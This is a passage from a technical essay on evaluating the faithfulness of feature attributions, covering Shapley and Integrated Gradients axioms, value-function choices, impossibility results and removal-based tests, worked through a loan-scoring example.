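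But this axiom also rules out the view that faithfulness concerns a model's internal computation. It requires the same attribution for the two loan programs, even though they check credit history and utilization in different orders. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that assigning blame for an output doesn't involve implementation details, and that training might produce either of two sets of parameters for the same function.

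Some of the axioms also can't be used to test a single attribution. Completeness can be checked on one list of scores, but linearity concerns how the scores for different models relate to one another, so no list can violate it alone.

### How the axioms single out a method

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a payoff satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Sarpong and Commey outline the proof, which starts with a rule that adds one point only if every feature in some group is present. Features outside the group get zero by dummy, those inside get equal shares by symmetry, and the shares add up to 1 by completeness. Every model with present-or-absent features and a baseline score of zero can be written as a weighted sum of such rules in exactly one way, so linearity determines each feature's share in all such models.

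The loan model is 4 times the rule for credit history and utilization together, plus 3 times the rule for delinquency and 2.5 times the rule for inquiries. Under the axioms, credit history and utilization therefore get 2 each, delinquency gets 3 and inquiries get 2.5. In the altered model, either credit history or utilization is enough to add the 4 points, so that part of the score is 4 times the rule for credit history, plus 4 times the rule for utilization, minus 4 times the rule for both together. Credit history and utilization each get 4 − 2 = 2 again.

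Lundberg and Lee's version of this theorem for SHAP leaves out symmetry, which they thought followed from their other axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi show that it doesn't. An explainer that always adds the features in the same order satisfies Lundberg and Lee's axioms, but it violates symmetry because it gives all the credit for the three-feature product to the last feature added.

When features can take intermediate values, infinitely many explainers satisfy the original four axioms, so singling one out requires more axioms. Many of these explainers are path methods, which add up the gradient along a route from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients uses the straight route, while Shapley values average over all the routes that change one feature at a time.

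In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that also preserves symmetry. Other researchers found counterexamples to both claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, describe the problems and repair the argument. A path method can follow a straight line whenever two symmetric features have equal values and a different path in all other cases, where the symmetry axiom does not apply. To exclude such methods, they add affine scale invariance, which requires, for example, the same attribution whether a temperature is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Among path methods whose paths never move a feature backwards, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both this axiom and symmetry.

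Another of their characterizations doesn't assume a path. It uses completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance and two further axioms. The first requires that no score be negative if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. The second, proportionality, requires the scores to be proportional to the features' values when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero.

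Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality, but Shapley values do not. For a model that returns $(x_1+x_2)^3$, with a baseline of zero and inputs of 5 and 1, the output is 216. Integrated Gradients divides it into 180 and 36, the same 5:1 ratio as the inputs, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Sundararajan and Najmi single out Shapley values with a fixed baseline by replacing proportionality with demand monotonicity, which requires that if the output never falls as a feature increases, that feature's score never falls either.

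Each uniqueness theorem shows that only one attribution method satisfies a given list of axioms, but people still have to choose the axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for dividing a return among investors than for explaining a model. They doubt that any single attribution method is best, and suggest using the more specialized axioms to judge when Integrated Gradients is the better choice.

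### What counts as an absent feature

Accepting Shapley's axioms still leaves the scores undetermined, because the axioms apply to a value function *v(S)*, which gives the model's score when only the features in *S* are present. Someone has to decide what the model's score is when a feature is "absent". There are three common answers:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{baseline: } & v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\text{rest}}) \\
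\text{marginal: } & v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr] \\
\text{conditional: } & v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]
\end{aligned}
$$

The baseline version fills in the missing features from one reference input, which so far has been an applicant with none of the four problems. If the reference applicant already has a short credit history, the scores become 0, 4, 3 and 2.5. They still add up to 9.5 and satisfy every axiom, but the 2 points that went to credit history now go to utilization.

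The marginal version fills in the missing features with values from the data, regardless of the known features' values. The conditional version averages only over data that match those values. The two agree when the features are independent but can differ greatly when they are correlated.

Sundararajan and Najmi give an example with two features, *x* and *y*, and a model that returns *y*² and ignores *x*. Nearly all the data are split evenly between the points (1, 1) and (1, 2), where the outputs are 1 and 4. The point we want to explain, (5, 5), is very rare.

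| | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Value with neither feature known | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Value with only *x* = 5 known | 25 | 2.5 |
| Value with only *y* = 5 known | 25 | 25 |
| Value with both known | 25 | 25 |
| **Shapley value of *x*** | **11.25** | **0** |
| **Shapley value of *y*** | **11.25** | **22.5** |

The conditional version gives *x* half the credit, because *x* is 5 only when *y* is 5, so learning *x* reveals the output. The marginal version gives *x* no credit, because changing *x* does not change the output. Both columns follow from Shapley's formula. The conditional values satisfy the dummy axiom for the value function but violate it for the model.

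This matters if *x* is a characteristic that lenders may not legally use. An auditor relying on conditional values could accuse a lender of using *x* when its model never did. Marginal values avoid this error, but computing them requires evaluating the model at points such as (5, 1), which never occur in the data and where a network's output may mean little.

The conditional version has another problem with continuous data. If each of an input's values appears nowhere else in the data, any one of them identifies the whole record, so all the features get equal credit whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model that used only three of ten features to predict the progression of diabetes, but the conditional version gave credit to the other seven as well. After the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten received identical scores. Averaging over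 similar records reduces the problem, but someone must decide how similar they have to be.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) criticize Shapley values even when the features are independent and the scores are exact. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, and irrelevant otherwise.

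Their main example is a small decision tree with four yes-or-no features. It returns 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1, and 0 otherwise. When all four features are 0, the output is 0. The values of the last three features guarantee this output, and changing any one of them would change it. The first feature is irrelevant because the output stays at 0 whatever its value. Yet its Shapley value is 0.1719, while each relevant feature gets −0.1198.

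The arithmetic is correct. The output averages 3/16 over all 16 possible inputs. Learning that the first feature is 0 doubles this average to 3/8, because the output is never 1 when that feature is 1. The Shapley value reflects such changes in the average, while Marques-Silva and Huang define relevance in terms of what guarantees the actual output.

They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.72 per cent of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one for at least one input. This happened in about a tenth of all combinations of function and input. An irrelevant feature had the largest score in only 1.9 per cent of the functions. Trained models are not a random sample of such functions, so we can't infer from these figures how often irrelevant features outrank relevant ones in practice. But *A Refutation of Shapley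 Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that this can happen with any number of features.

Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that Shapley values for explainability were "fundamentally flawed". A year later, in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) attributed the problem to the value function instead. They kept Shapley's formula but set *v(S)* to 1 if the features in *S* guarantee the prediction, and to 0 if they don't. A feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the decision tree, the first feature gets 0 and the other three get 1/3 each.

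The new value function also reverses the ranking for the loan applicant. Suppose again that the lender refuses anyone who scores above 6. A group of features guarantees a refusal exactly when it contains credit history, utilization, and at least one of delinquency and inquiries. The Shapley values become 5/12 each for credit history and utilization and 1/12 each for delinquency and inquiries. A notice with two reasons would now list credit history and utilization, the same pair that leave-one-out gives.

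With this repair, the scores depend only on whether the prediction changes, so they no longer show how many points each feature adds. They can also be much harder to compute. For some classes of model, fast algorithms exist for ordinary SHAP scores, but computing the new ones is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast algorithm and there probably isn't one.

I think the reply is right that the value function causes the problem, but calling the original scores flawed goes too far. They accurately describe how the average output changes as features become known, though they are misleading if people use them to find out what guaranteed a decision.

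### What a score reveals about nearby inputs

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed a little, but a complete explainer's score alone doesn't determine even which way the output would move. For example, the one-feature models $f(t) = t$ and $g(t) = 5t - 4t^2$ both go from 0 to 1 as the input goes from a baseline of 0 to 1, so any complete explainer gives the feature a score of 1 in both. If the input then rises to 1.1, the output of $f$ rises to 1.1 and the output of $g$ falls to 0.66.

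Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. A user sees an explainer's scores and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near the input, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". Let *p* be the lowest probability of a correct answer among models for which the first hypothesis is true, and *q* the lowest among models for which the second is true. For any complete and linear explainer, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients,

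$$p + q \le 1$$

Someone who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would have *p* = *q* = 1/2, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline, which can be one input or a distribution, must lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The model class must also be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't, and most explainers give the right answer for them.

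To prove the theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues build a model that depends on only one feature. By linearity and completeness, that feature's score must equal the output at the input minus the average output at the baseline. Changing the model away from the input changes the baseline average, so the score can be set to any number, whatever the model does near the input. One model can therefore rise near the input and another fall while both have the same score, and a user can't tell from the score which is which. Leave-one-out isn't complete in general, but it gives the same score as a complete method when only one feature matters, so the construction applies to it too.

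A user may not need a method that works for every possible model, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten small networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They moved each feature by up to a tenth of its range and recorded how the output changed. Then they tested whether the attributions could predict which direction raised the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

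These results undermine a common use of attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the outcome measure. Scores near zero alone don't justify that conclusion. But the theorem doesn't make a score of 1 false for either *f* or *g*, since the feature did account for a rise of 1 from the baseline in both models. The mistake is using that score to predict the effect of a small change.

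The theorem doesn't rule out other ways to answer the user's question. For a sufficiently small change, the gradient is enough, and here it is 1 for *f* and −3 for *g*. For larger changes, the user can run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if the output can't change faster than some known rate. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. According to their formula, about five runs are enough to detect such a feature more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. Asking the same question about ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should first state exactly what they want to know,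 and then look for a method that answers it.

### Approximations and assumptions

Using the gradient instead creates a different error. Near an input of 1, the gradient of −3 predicts *g* very well, but extending the same straight line back to 0 predicts an output of 4 when the true output is 0. The complete score of 1 gets the output at 0 right but the direction near 1 wrong. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju prove a general "no free lunch" result of this kind in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022). They treat attributions as simple approximations to the model within some neighbourhood. In Bilodeau and colleagues' summary, each of a group of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients always has a neighbourhood where its attribution doesn't match the model. The user therefore has to decide which neighbourhood matters.

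Sarpong and Commey conclude more broadly in their July 2026 survey that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". They trace the assumptions to five choices. Three of these, the value function, the reference input and the path, appeared above. The fourth is the distribution of perturbed inputs, which defines "nearby" in LIME. The fifth is the conservation rule, which is used by explainers that pass the output score back through a network layer by layer and keep the total constant. The rule determines how each layer divides the total, and different rules can give different attributions for the same network.

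The survey overstates two of the results it relies on. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what users can infer from attribution scores. The survey describes it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the theorem's axioms. Several of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's characterizations of Integrated Gradients don't fix the path in advance, although the survey claims that every characterization does. All of them take the baseline as given, however, so the survey's main conclusion still stands.

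Sarpong and Commey add that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct usually means asking which axioms one prefers. The choice can be less arbitrary than this suggests, because the purpose of an attribution can determine which axioms matter. For example, an auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden characteristic needs the dummy axiom to hold for the model itself, which rules out conditional Shapley values.

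## Removing features and measuring the change

The most widely used tests of faithfulness are based on the idea that if a feature mattered to a model's output, removing it should change the output. A researcher removes the features that an attribution ranks highest, or keeps only those, then runs the model again and measures how much the score changes. These tests don't require axioms or a judgment about which features look important, but the researcher has to replace the removed features with something, and the choice of replacement causes many of the tests' problems.

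### Pixel flipping, insertion and deletion

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed a removal test for heatmaps, which are image attributions drawn as coloured overlays. They wanted something more objective than judging heatmaps by eye. Their procedure, a form of *pixel flipping*, has four steps:

1. Rank the regions of the image by their attribution scores.
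2. Replace the highest-ranked region with random colours.
3. Run the model and record its score for the original class.
4. Replace the next region as well, and continue until *L* regions have gone.

The recorded scores form a curve, and a steep early fall counts in the attribution's favour. The usual summary is the *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\Bigl\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \bigl[s(x^{(0)}) - s(x^{(k)})\bigr] \Bigr\rangle$$

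Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after *k* replacements, and the angle brackets stand for an average over many images. A higher AOPC is better. Some papers, such as *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), instead report the area *under* the curve, where lower is better. Samek and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, replacing the lowest-ranked regions first. If the attribution is good, the score should then stay high through many replacements, so the gap between the two curves should be large.

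Researchers compared three kinds of heatmap on three large collections of photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and keeps the total constant, did better than a gradient method and a method called deconvolution. Several of the researchers had helped to invent LRP. They also point out that a gradient heatmap marks the pixels whose change would make an image look more or less like a car, rather than the pixels that made the model recognize a car. The gradient method may therefore have done worse partly because it measures something different, not because it is inaccurate.

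*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced an explainer of the same name, which covers random parts of an image many times and gives high scores to pixels that tend to be visible when the model's output is high. The paper also introduced two tests similar to pixel flipping. The *deletion* test removes pixels in order of importance and measures the area under the curve of the model's output. The *insertion* test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. It uses a blurred copy because sharp pixels on an empty canvas create edges that the model may react to. For text, the ERASER benchmarks similarly average comprehensiveness and sufficiency over highlighted passages of several lengths.

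We can run pixel flipping exactly on the original loan model, where credit history and utilization add 4 points only if both are present. The table gives the applicant's score after each removal.

| Features removed | Leave-one-out order | Shapley order | Best order | Average of all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
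| 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **AOPC** | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| **AOPC, lowest-ranked first** | 5.4 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| **Difference** | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |

The leave-one-out list does worse than a random order, although each of its scores exactly measures the effect of removing one feature alone. It ranks credit history and utilization first, and once one of them is removed, removing the other changes nothing. The order with the highest AOPC puts credit history first and utilization last, although the two features play identical roles in the model.

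This is a problem for the common practice of judging attributions against reference orders. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends comparing every attribution with a random order, as the uninformative case, and with the best order a brute-force search can find, which it also regards as a valid explanation. *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (2020) plots its AOPC curves relative to a random one. These reference points are sensible when features contribute more or less independently, but in the loan model they would lead a researcher to reject a list of correct scores and to tell the applicant that high utilization mattered least.

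### Strange inputs

A photograph partly covered by squares of random colour is an *out-of-distribution* input, meaning it is unlike anything in the model's training data. If the score for "dog" falls after the squares cover a dog's face, the curve doesn't show whether the drop came from losing information the model was using or from the unfamiliar squares themselves.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) shows the problem by adding random heatmaps to a comparison of popular explainers. A random heatmap scatters the removed pixels over the whole image, so the remaining pixels lose their neighbours. The study found that the model's score falls both because of this isolation and because the information in the removed pixels is lost. An explainer that scatters its high scores can therefore do well on the test without finding the right pixels.

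Softer replacements do not remove the difficulty. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) filled the gaps by inpainting, which guesses the missing pixels from their surroundings and avoids obvious artefacts. It compared three explainers on two image networks. With Integrated Gradients, the score fell fastest at first but then levelled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, carefully placed change that makes a model misread them, although a person still sees the same object. LRP and occlusion (covering one patch at a time) did not produce such examples. Changing the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest clearly affected the output, but the quick fall is poor evidence that the explainer had found what the network normally uses to recognize the object.

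Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) raise a more general concern in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Training determines a model's output on inputs like the training data, but on very different inputs the output also depends on chance factors such as the network's random initial weights. People usually take an explanation to describe what the model learned, so they will misread one that partly reflects these chance factors.

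This could happen to the lender if every past applicant had either both delinquency and a run of inquiries or neither. A model that adds 3 points for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries would then fit the data as well as one that adds 5.5 and 0, or one that adds 8.5 and −3, because all three give every past applicant the same score. Resetting delinquency alone would lower the score by 3, 5.5 or 8.5 points, depending on which model the training happened to produce.

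Whether this makes the test invalid depends on what the attribution is used to claim. A model has a definite output for every input, however strange. If the claim is only that covering these pixels with grey lowers the score by 0.4, then covering them with grey is the right way to check it, even if the resulting image is strange. The objection applies when someone takes the drop as evidence of what the model relies on in ordinary photographs.

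### What to put in the gap

Researchers have removed features in several ways, none of them neutral. In images, they have filled the gaps with black, grey, the dataset's average colour, blur, noise, inpainting and the output of generative models. In text, they have deleted words, replaced them with a mask token or set their internal representations to zero.

Integrated Gradients multiplies by the distance between each pixel and a baseline. With a black baseline, it therefore gives every fully black pixel a score of zero, even if the network is recognizing a black cat. A removal test that replaces pixels with black leaves those pixels unchanged, so its result matches their scores. If the test uses grey instead, replacing the same pixels could erase the cat. An attribution method can therefore gain an advantage just by using the same baseline as the test.

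An explainer and a test can share assumptions beyond the choice of baseline. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) evaluated RISE and an improved version, RISE+, with both the ordinary deletion test and a modified one, Deletion+. On one image network, RISE scored 0.411 and RISE+ 0.354 on the ordinary test, where lower is better, and 0.256 and 0.192 on Deletion+. The RISE+ score was about 14 per cent lower than the RISE score on the ordinary test and 25 per cent lower on Deletion+. Another modified explainer, OCCLUSION+, showed an advantage mainly on Deletion+. Deletion+ may be more accurate, or it may favour these explainers because they come from the same work and share its assumptions. These figures don't show which explanation is right.

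In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared 40 ways of replacing removed features, from average colours to diffusion models. They found that pixel-flipping benchmarks can give contradictory rankings of explainers, and that the disagreement grew when some benchmarks removed the most important features first and others the least important. They proposed a score for how far each replacement takes the model outside its normal range, and found that replacements with similar scores gave consistent rankings.

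They also proposed combining the two removal orders into one measure, which produced consistent rankings across the replacements. If grey patches lower the score by about the same amount whichever regions they cover, subtracting one curve from the other cancels that part of the drop. In the loan model, where no input is strange, the subtraction instead helps by moving the odd "best" order from first place to well behind the Shapley order. It doesn't help the leave-one-out list, which ends up below zero. For images, the cancellation is only approximate. If an explainer highlights one compact area, removing its top-ranked pixels first leaves a solid hole, while removing them last leaves a ragged background, and a network may respond to the two differently.

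Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words on six text datasets and found that some produced stranger inputs than others. They also searched directly for the set of words with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness score. Of the methods they tested, including LIME and Integrated Gradients, only a local search that they introduced consistently did better than trying sets of words at random. It beat the next-best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness. Researchers could replace most explainers with this search if these scores defined faithfulness, but if the scores are only a partial test, the search may find sets of words that score well only because of the test's weaknesses.

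### Retraining on the damaged inputs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar inputs by training a new model on the altered ones. They introduced this test, remove and retrain (ROAR), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They computed an attribution for every training and test image, replaced a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered training images. Then they measured its accuracy on the altered test images. A large loss of accuracy is evidence in favour of the attribution method, because it suggests that the removed pixels held information that the network could not recover from the rest.

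When the researchers replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the original network's accuracy fell below 1 per cent, but a network retrained on the altered images still got more than 60 per cent right. So most of the original network's failure came from the unfamiliar inputs, not from missing information. Several popular explainers, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, were no better than random choice at identifying important pixels. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat random choice. The first averages squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the second takes the variance of the gradients over those copies.

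ROAR's results do not show that most explainers are unfaithful, because ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained model rather than the model they explained. This change to the model, as well as the input, is why Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework. Retraining matters when features are redundant. Suppose the lender has two identical columns for missed payments, from two credit agencies, and the model reads only the first. A faithful attribution gives all 3 points to the first column. If we remove that column and retrain, the new model can read the second one and lose no accuracy, so the faithful attribution looks worthless. If an unfaithful attribution splits the points between the columns, we remove both, accuracy falls, and the attribution looks much better.

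Retraining can also teach the new model to use the damage. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, altered 70 per cent of the pixels in each image of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In one version they covered a circle in the centre, where the object usually is. In the other they covered the centre and a small region at the edge, whose position depended on the class. The model retrained on the first version reached an accuracy of 0.66. The model retrained on the second reached 0.88 because it had learned to identify the class from the position of the damaged edge. An explainer could leave similar clues by accident, for instance by removing a bird-shaped patch from every picture of a bird. The retrained model would then recognize birds by the shape of the hole, and its high accuracy would count against the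 explainer under ROAR.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed this leak in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* and found that the shape of the removed area could strongly affect the results, regardless of the pixel values inside it. Their remedy, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the removed area harder to detect by setting each missing pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours and adding a little noise. Since many of those neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together as a system of linear equations. With this change, different versions of the removal test agreed more closely, and the researchers could drop the retraining step, which saved up to 99 per cent of the computation.

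ROAD has an advantage over ROAR because it tests the model that the attribution is supposed to explain. But filling a large patch from its edges produces a smooth blur, and a photograph with a blur in the middle may still be out of distribution. If the pixels around a small gap are enough to reconstruct its contents, ROAD may also put back some of the information it was meant to remove. Averaging the neighbours makes sense for pixels but not for words or the entries on a loan application.

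### Training the model to expect gaps

Researchers can also make the altered inputs ordinary for the model by training it on them. Hase and colleagues proposed a simple version, which trains the model on inputs whose missing features are replaced in the same way as in the later test. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) developed the idea in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuning a language model on both complete text and text with random words masked, so that it learned to make predictions from whatever remained. They applied the method to 16 datasets, used statistical tests to check that the masked inputs were in distribution, and evaluated nine explainers. Explainers that work by masking words became consistently more faithful by this measure.

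Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, stress that this approach requires no change to a model's architecture, so it can work with general-purpose models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2. The remaining challenges they list include maintaining the model's performance and making sure that it operates in distribution. Searching for the best explanation is also hard because each word is either masked or not, so the search can't move in small steps.

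The results of this method describe the model trained on masked inputs. That is fine if the developer intends to use this model, but the explainers may rank differently on a model trained in the ordinary way. A lender who wants to check attributions for a model already in use can't do so by training another model on masked inputs. Masking words at random also differs from masking the words an explainer has chosen. If random masking hides half the words in a film review, some of the words of praise usually remain. An explainer may select every word of praise, and masking them all leaves a kind of text that the model rarely saw in training.

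Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) address some of these problems in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs, without using any explainer, so the shape of an explanation can't leak into the training. During the test, they remove random samples of the top-ranked features instead of all of them at once, and average the results. They keep each sample small enough to resemble the masks from fine-tuning.

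To check this, the researchers made an explainer's output worse in stages, which gave them a known order from best to worst. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier measures did, on images, text and time series. This is a useful check of whether the measure notices added errors, but it doesn't show that the explainer was faithful before its output was made worse, or that the measure can correctly compare two explainers that fail in different ways. The fine-tuned copy is also a different model from the original, although probably a much closer one than a network trained from scratch, as in ROAR.

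### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn these concerns into a definition. An attribution is faithful, in their sense, for a stated set of interventions and a tolerance *ξ* if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* requires the scores to predict the effects of the interventions:

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

Here Δ is the observed change in the output and Δ̂ is the change the scores predict. *Validity* requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. A test that removes words and fills the gaps with arbitrary replacements does not meet this requirement, even if the scores predict the results perfectly.

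The definition improves on a bare removal score because its users must state which interventions count and how much error is acceptable, but they still have to make both choices themselves. In the loan model, the leave-one-out scores exactly predict the effect of removing any one feature, while the Shapley values are off by up to 2 points. If the interventions include removing any group of features, the largest error is 4 points for leave-one-out and 2 for Shapley. With a tolerance of 3 points, the Shapley values would then be faithful and the leave-one-out scores would not.

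No list of four attribution scores is perfect here. Removing credit history, utilization, or both lowers the model's output by the same 4 points. If a list gives these two features scores of *a* and *b*, its errors are at least 4 − *a*, 4 − *b* and *a* + *b* − 4. These add up to 4, so at least one error must be 4/3 or more. If the tolerance were below 4/3, this model would have no faithful attribution.

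The paper's main product is Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. It learns to fill in text after random tokens (words or parts of words) are replaced by a mask token, so a missing token is a normal input for it. The model also passes most of its computation through a layer of more than 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels. On average, it came within about 10 per cent of the benchmark performance of comparable open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller models, adding the concept layer had a small effect on how performance improved with more computing power, and the researchers found no sign that the loss in performance grows with model size.

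These results suggest that developers can build in a well-defined "absent" state without ruining a model. They are weaker evidence about feature attributions, because the four interpretability measures in the scaling study all concern the concepts. One, for example, is the share of the size of Steerling's output scores that comes from the concept layer, which is about 88 per cent. None tests whether the scores for input tokens agree with the effect of masking those tokens.

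The paper defines a token's score as the change in the output when a mask replaces the token, which is a leave-one-out score, but Steerling computes it with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline. The two can differ if all the tokens move away from the baseline together, as in the standard method. In the loan model, for example, Integrated Gradients gave credit history 2 points where leave-one-out gave 4. Madsen and colleagues write that the path runs through states the model was trained on. But masking trains a model only on whole tokens and whole masks, and most of the path consists of numerical mixtures of the two. The validity condition therefore holds more clearly for the two ends of the path than for the points between them.

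### Soundness and completeness

Pixel flipping, insertion, deletion and ROAD use only the order of the features and ignore the sizes of their attributions. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two attributions for the same three features, (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100). Both give the same order of removal and therefore identical results, although the second implies that one feature matters far more than the others.

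They propose two measures that also use the sizes of the scores. Let *A* be the set of features with a positive attribution and *U* the set of features the model actually uses. If feature *i* has attribution $\phi_i$ and provides an amount $u_i$ of predictive information,

$$\text{soundness} = \frac{\sum_{i\in A\cap U}\phi_i}{\sum_{i\in A}\phi_i} \qquad\qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_{i\in A\cap U}u_i}{\sum_{i\in U}u_i}$$

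Soundness is the share of the attribution that falls on features the model uses. Completeness, which is unrelated to the completeness axiom, is the share of the model's information that the attribution includes. An attribution that marks one useful pixel and nothing else is perfectly sound but very incomplete, while one that marks the whole image is complete but probably not sound.

Nobody knows *U* or $u_i$ for a real network, so Li and colleagues estimate soundness and completeness from the network's accuracy. For soundness, they add features to an empty input in batches, starting with the highest scores. If a batch barely raises accuracy, they count its features as useless. They stop at a chosen accuracy and calculate what share of the added features' total attribution went to useful batches. For completeness, they remove every feature whose score exceeds some threshold and measure how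 much accuracy the network loses. In both cases they fill in the missing features with ROAD's averaging method.

Li and colleagues tested whether the measures respond to the sizes of scores by altering heatmaps for an image network so that the scores changed a lot but their order changed very little. They measured the smallest distance between the result curves for the original and altered heatmaps. It averaged 0.503 for completeness and 0.183 for soundness, but only 0.019 for deletion and 0.014 for ROAD. None of the explainers they compared was best on both of the new measures, completeness and soundness. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the most influential region of an image, was relatively complete. Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from a network's later layers, was relatively sound. Li and colleagues suggest that a doctor who must not miss a relevant feature should prefer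 completeness, and that soundness matters more where wrongly marking a feature as relevant would do harm.

Separating these two kinds of error is useful, but soundness is less sensitive to the size of attributions than it seems. It penalizes attribution given to useless features, but not a bad division of attribution among useful ones. If the model in the earlier example uses all three features, the attributions (1, 2, 3) and (1, 1.1, 100) both have a soundness of 1.

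The estimate can also go wrong when features work together. Suppose we apply the soundness procedure to the loan applicant, adding one feature at a time and using the score in place of accuracy. The Shapley order adds delinquency, then inquiries, then credit history. Adding credit history changes nothing because utilization is still missing, so the procedure counts credit history as useless. It then adds utilization and attributes all 4 points to it. The estimated soundness is 7.5/9.5, or 0.79, although the true value is 1 because the model uses all four features. Li and colleagues recognize this danger and add features in batches to reduce it, which helps when the features that work together are in the same batch.

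### What a failed removal test refutes

Whether a removal test is necessary for faithfulness depends on what the attribution claims, and each claim calls for a different test.

| Claim | Matching test | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing this feature with a given value lowers the output by this much | Make that replacement and compare | Same model, same replacement value |
| The scores add up to the whole change from the baseline | Replace everything at once | Same baseline |
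| Removing any group lowers the output by the sum of its scores | Agreement over groups of features | A stated tolerance |
| Removing these *k* features has the largest effect of any *k* | Comprehensiveness, compared with other groups of *k* | Same *k* and same replacement |
| These features alone nearly preserve the output | Sufficiency | A stated limit on the drop |
| The model relies on these features for ordinary inputs | Removal that leaves the input in distribution | Evidence that the model can handle the gaps |
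| The data contain little other information about the answer | ROAR | The damage must not reveal the answer |

The first two tests are the clearest. If an explainer reports leave-one-out scores and replacing a single feature changes the output by a different amount than its score, the score is wrong, even if the replacement creates an unusual input. Shapley values with a fixed baseline must pass the second test because they satisfy the completeness axiom. They don't have to pass the first, since a Shapley value doesn't predict the effect of removing a single feature.

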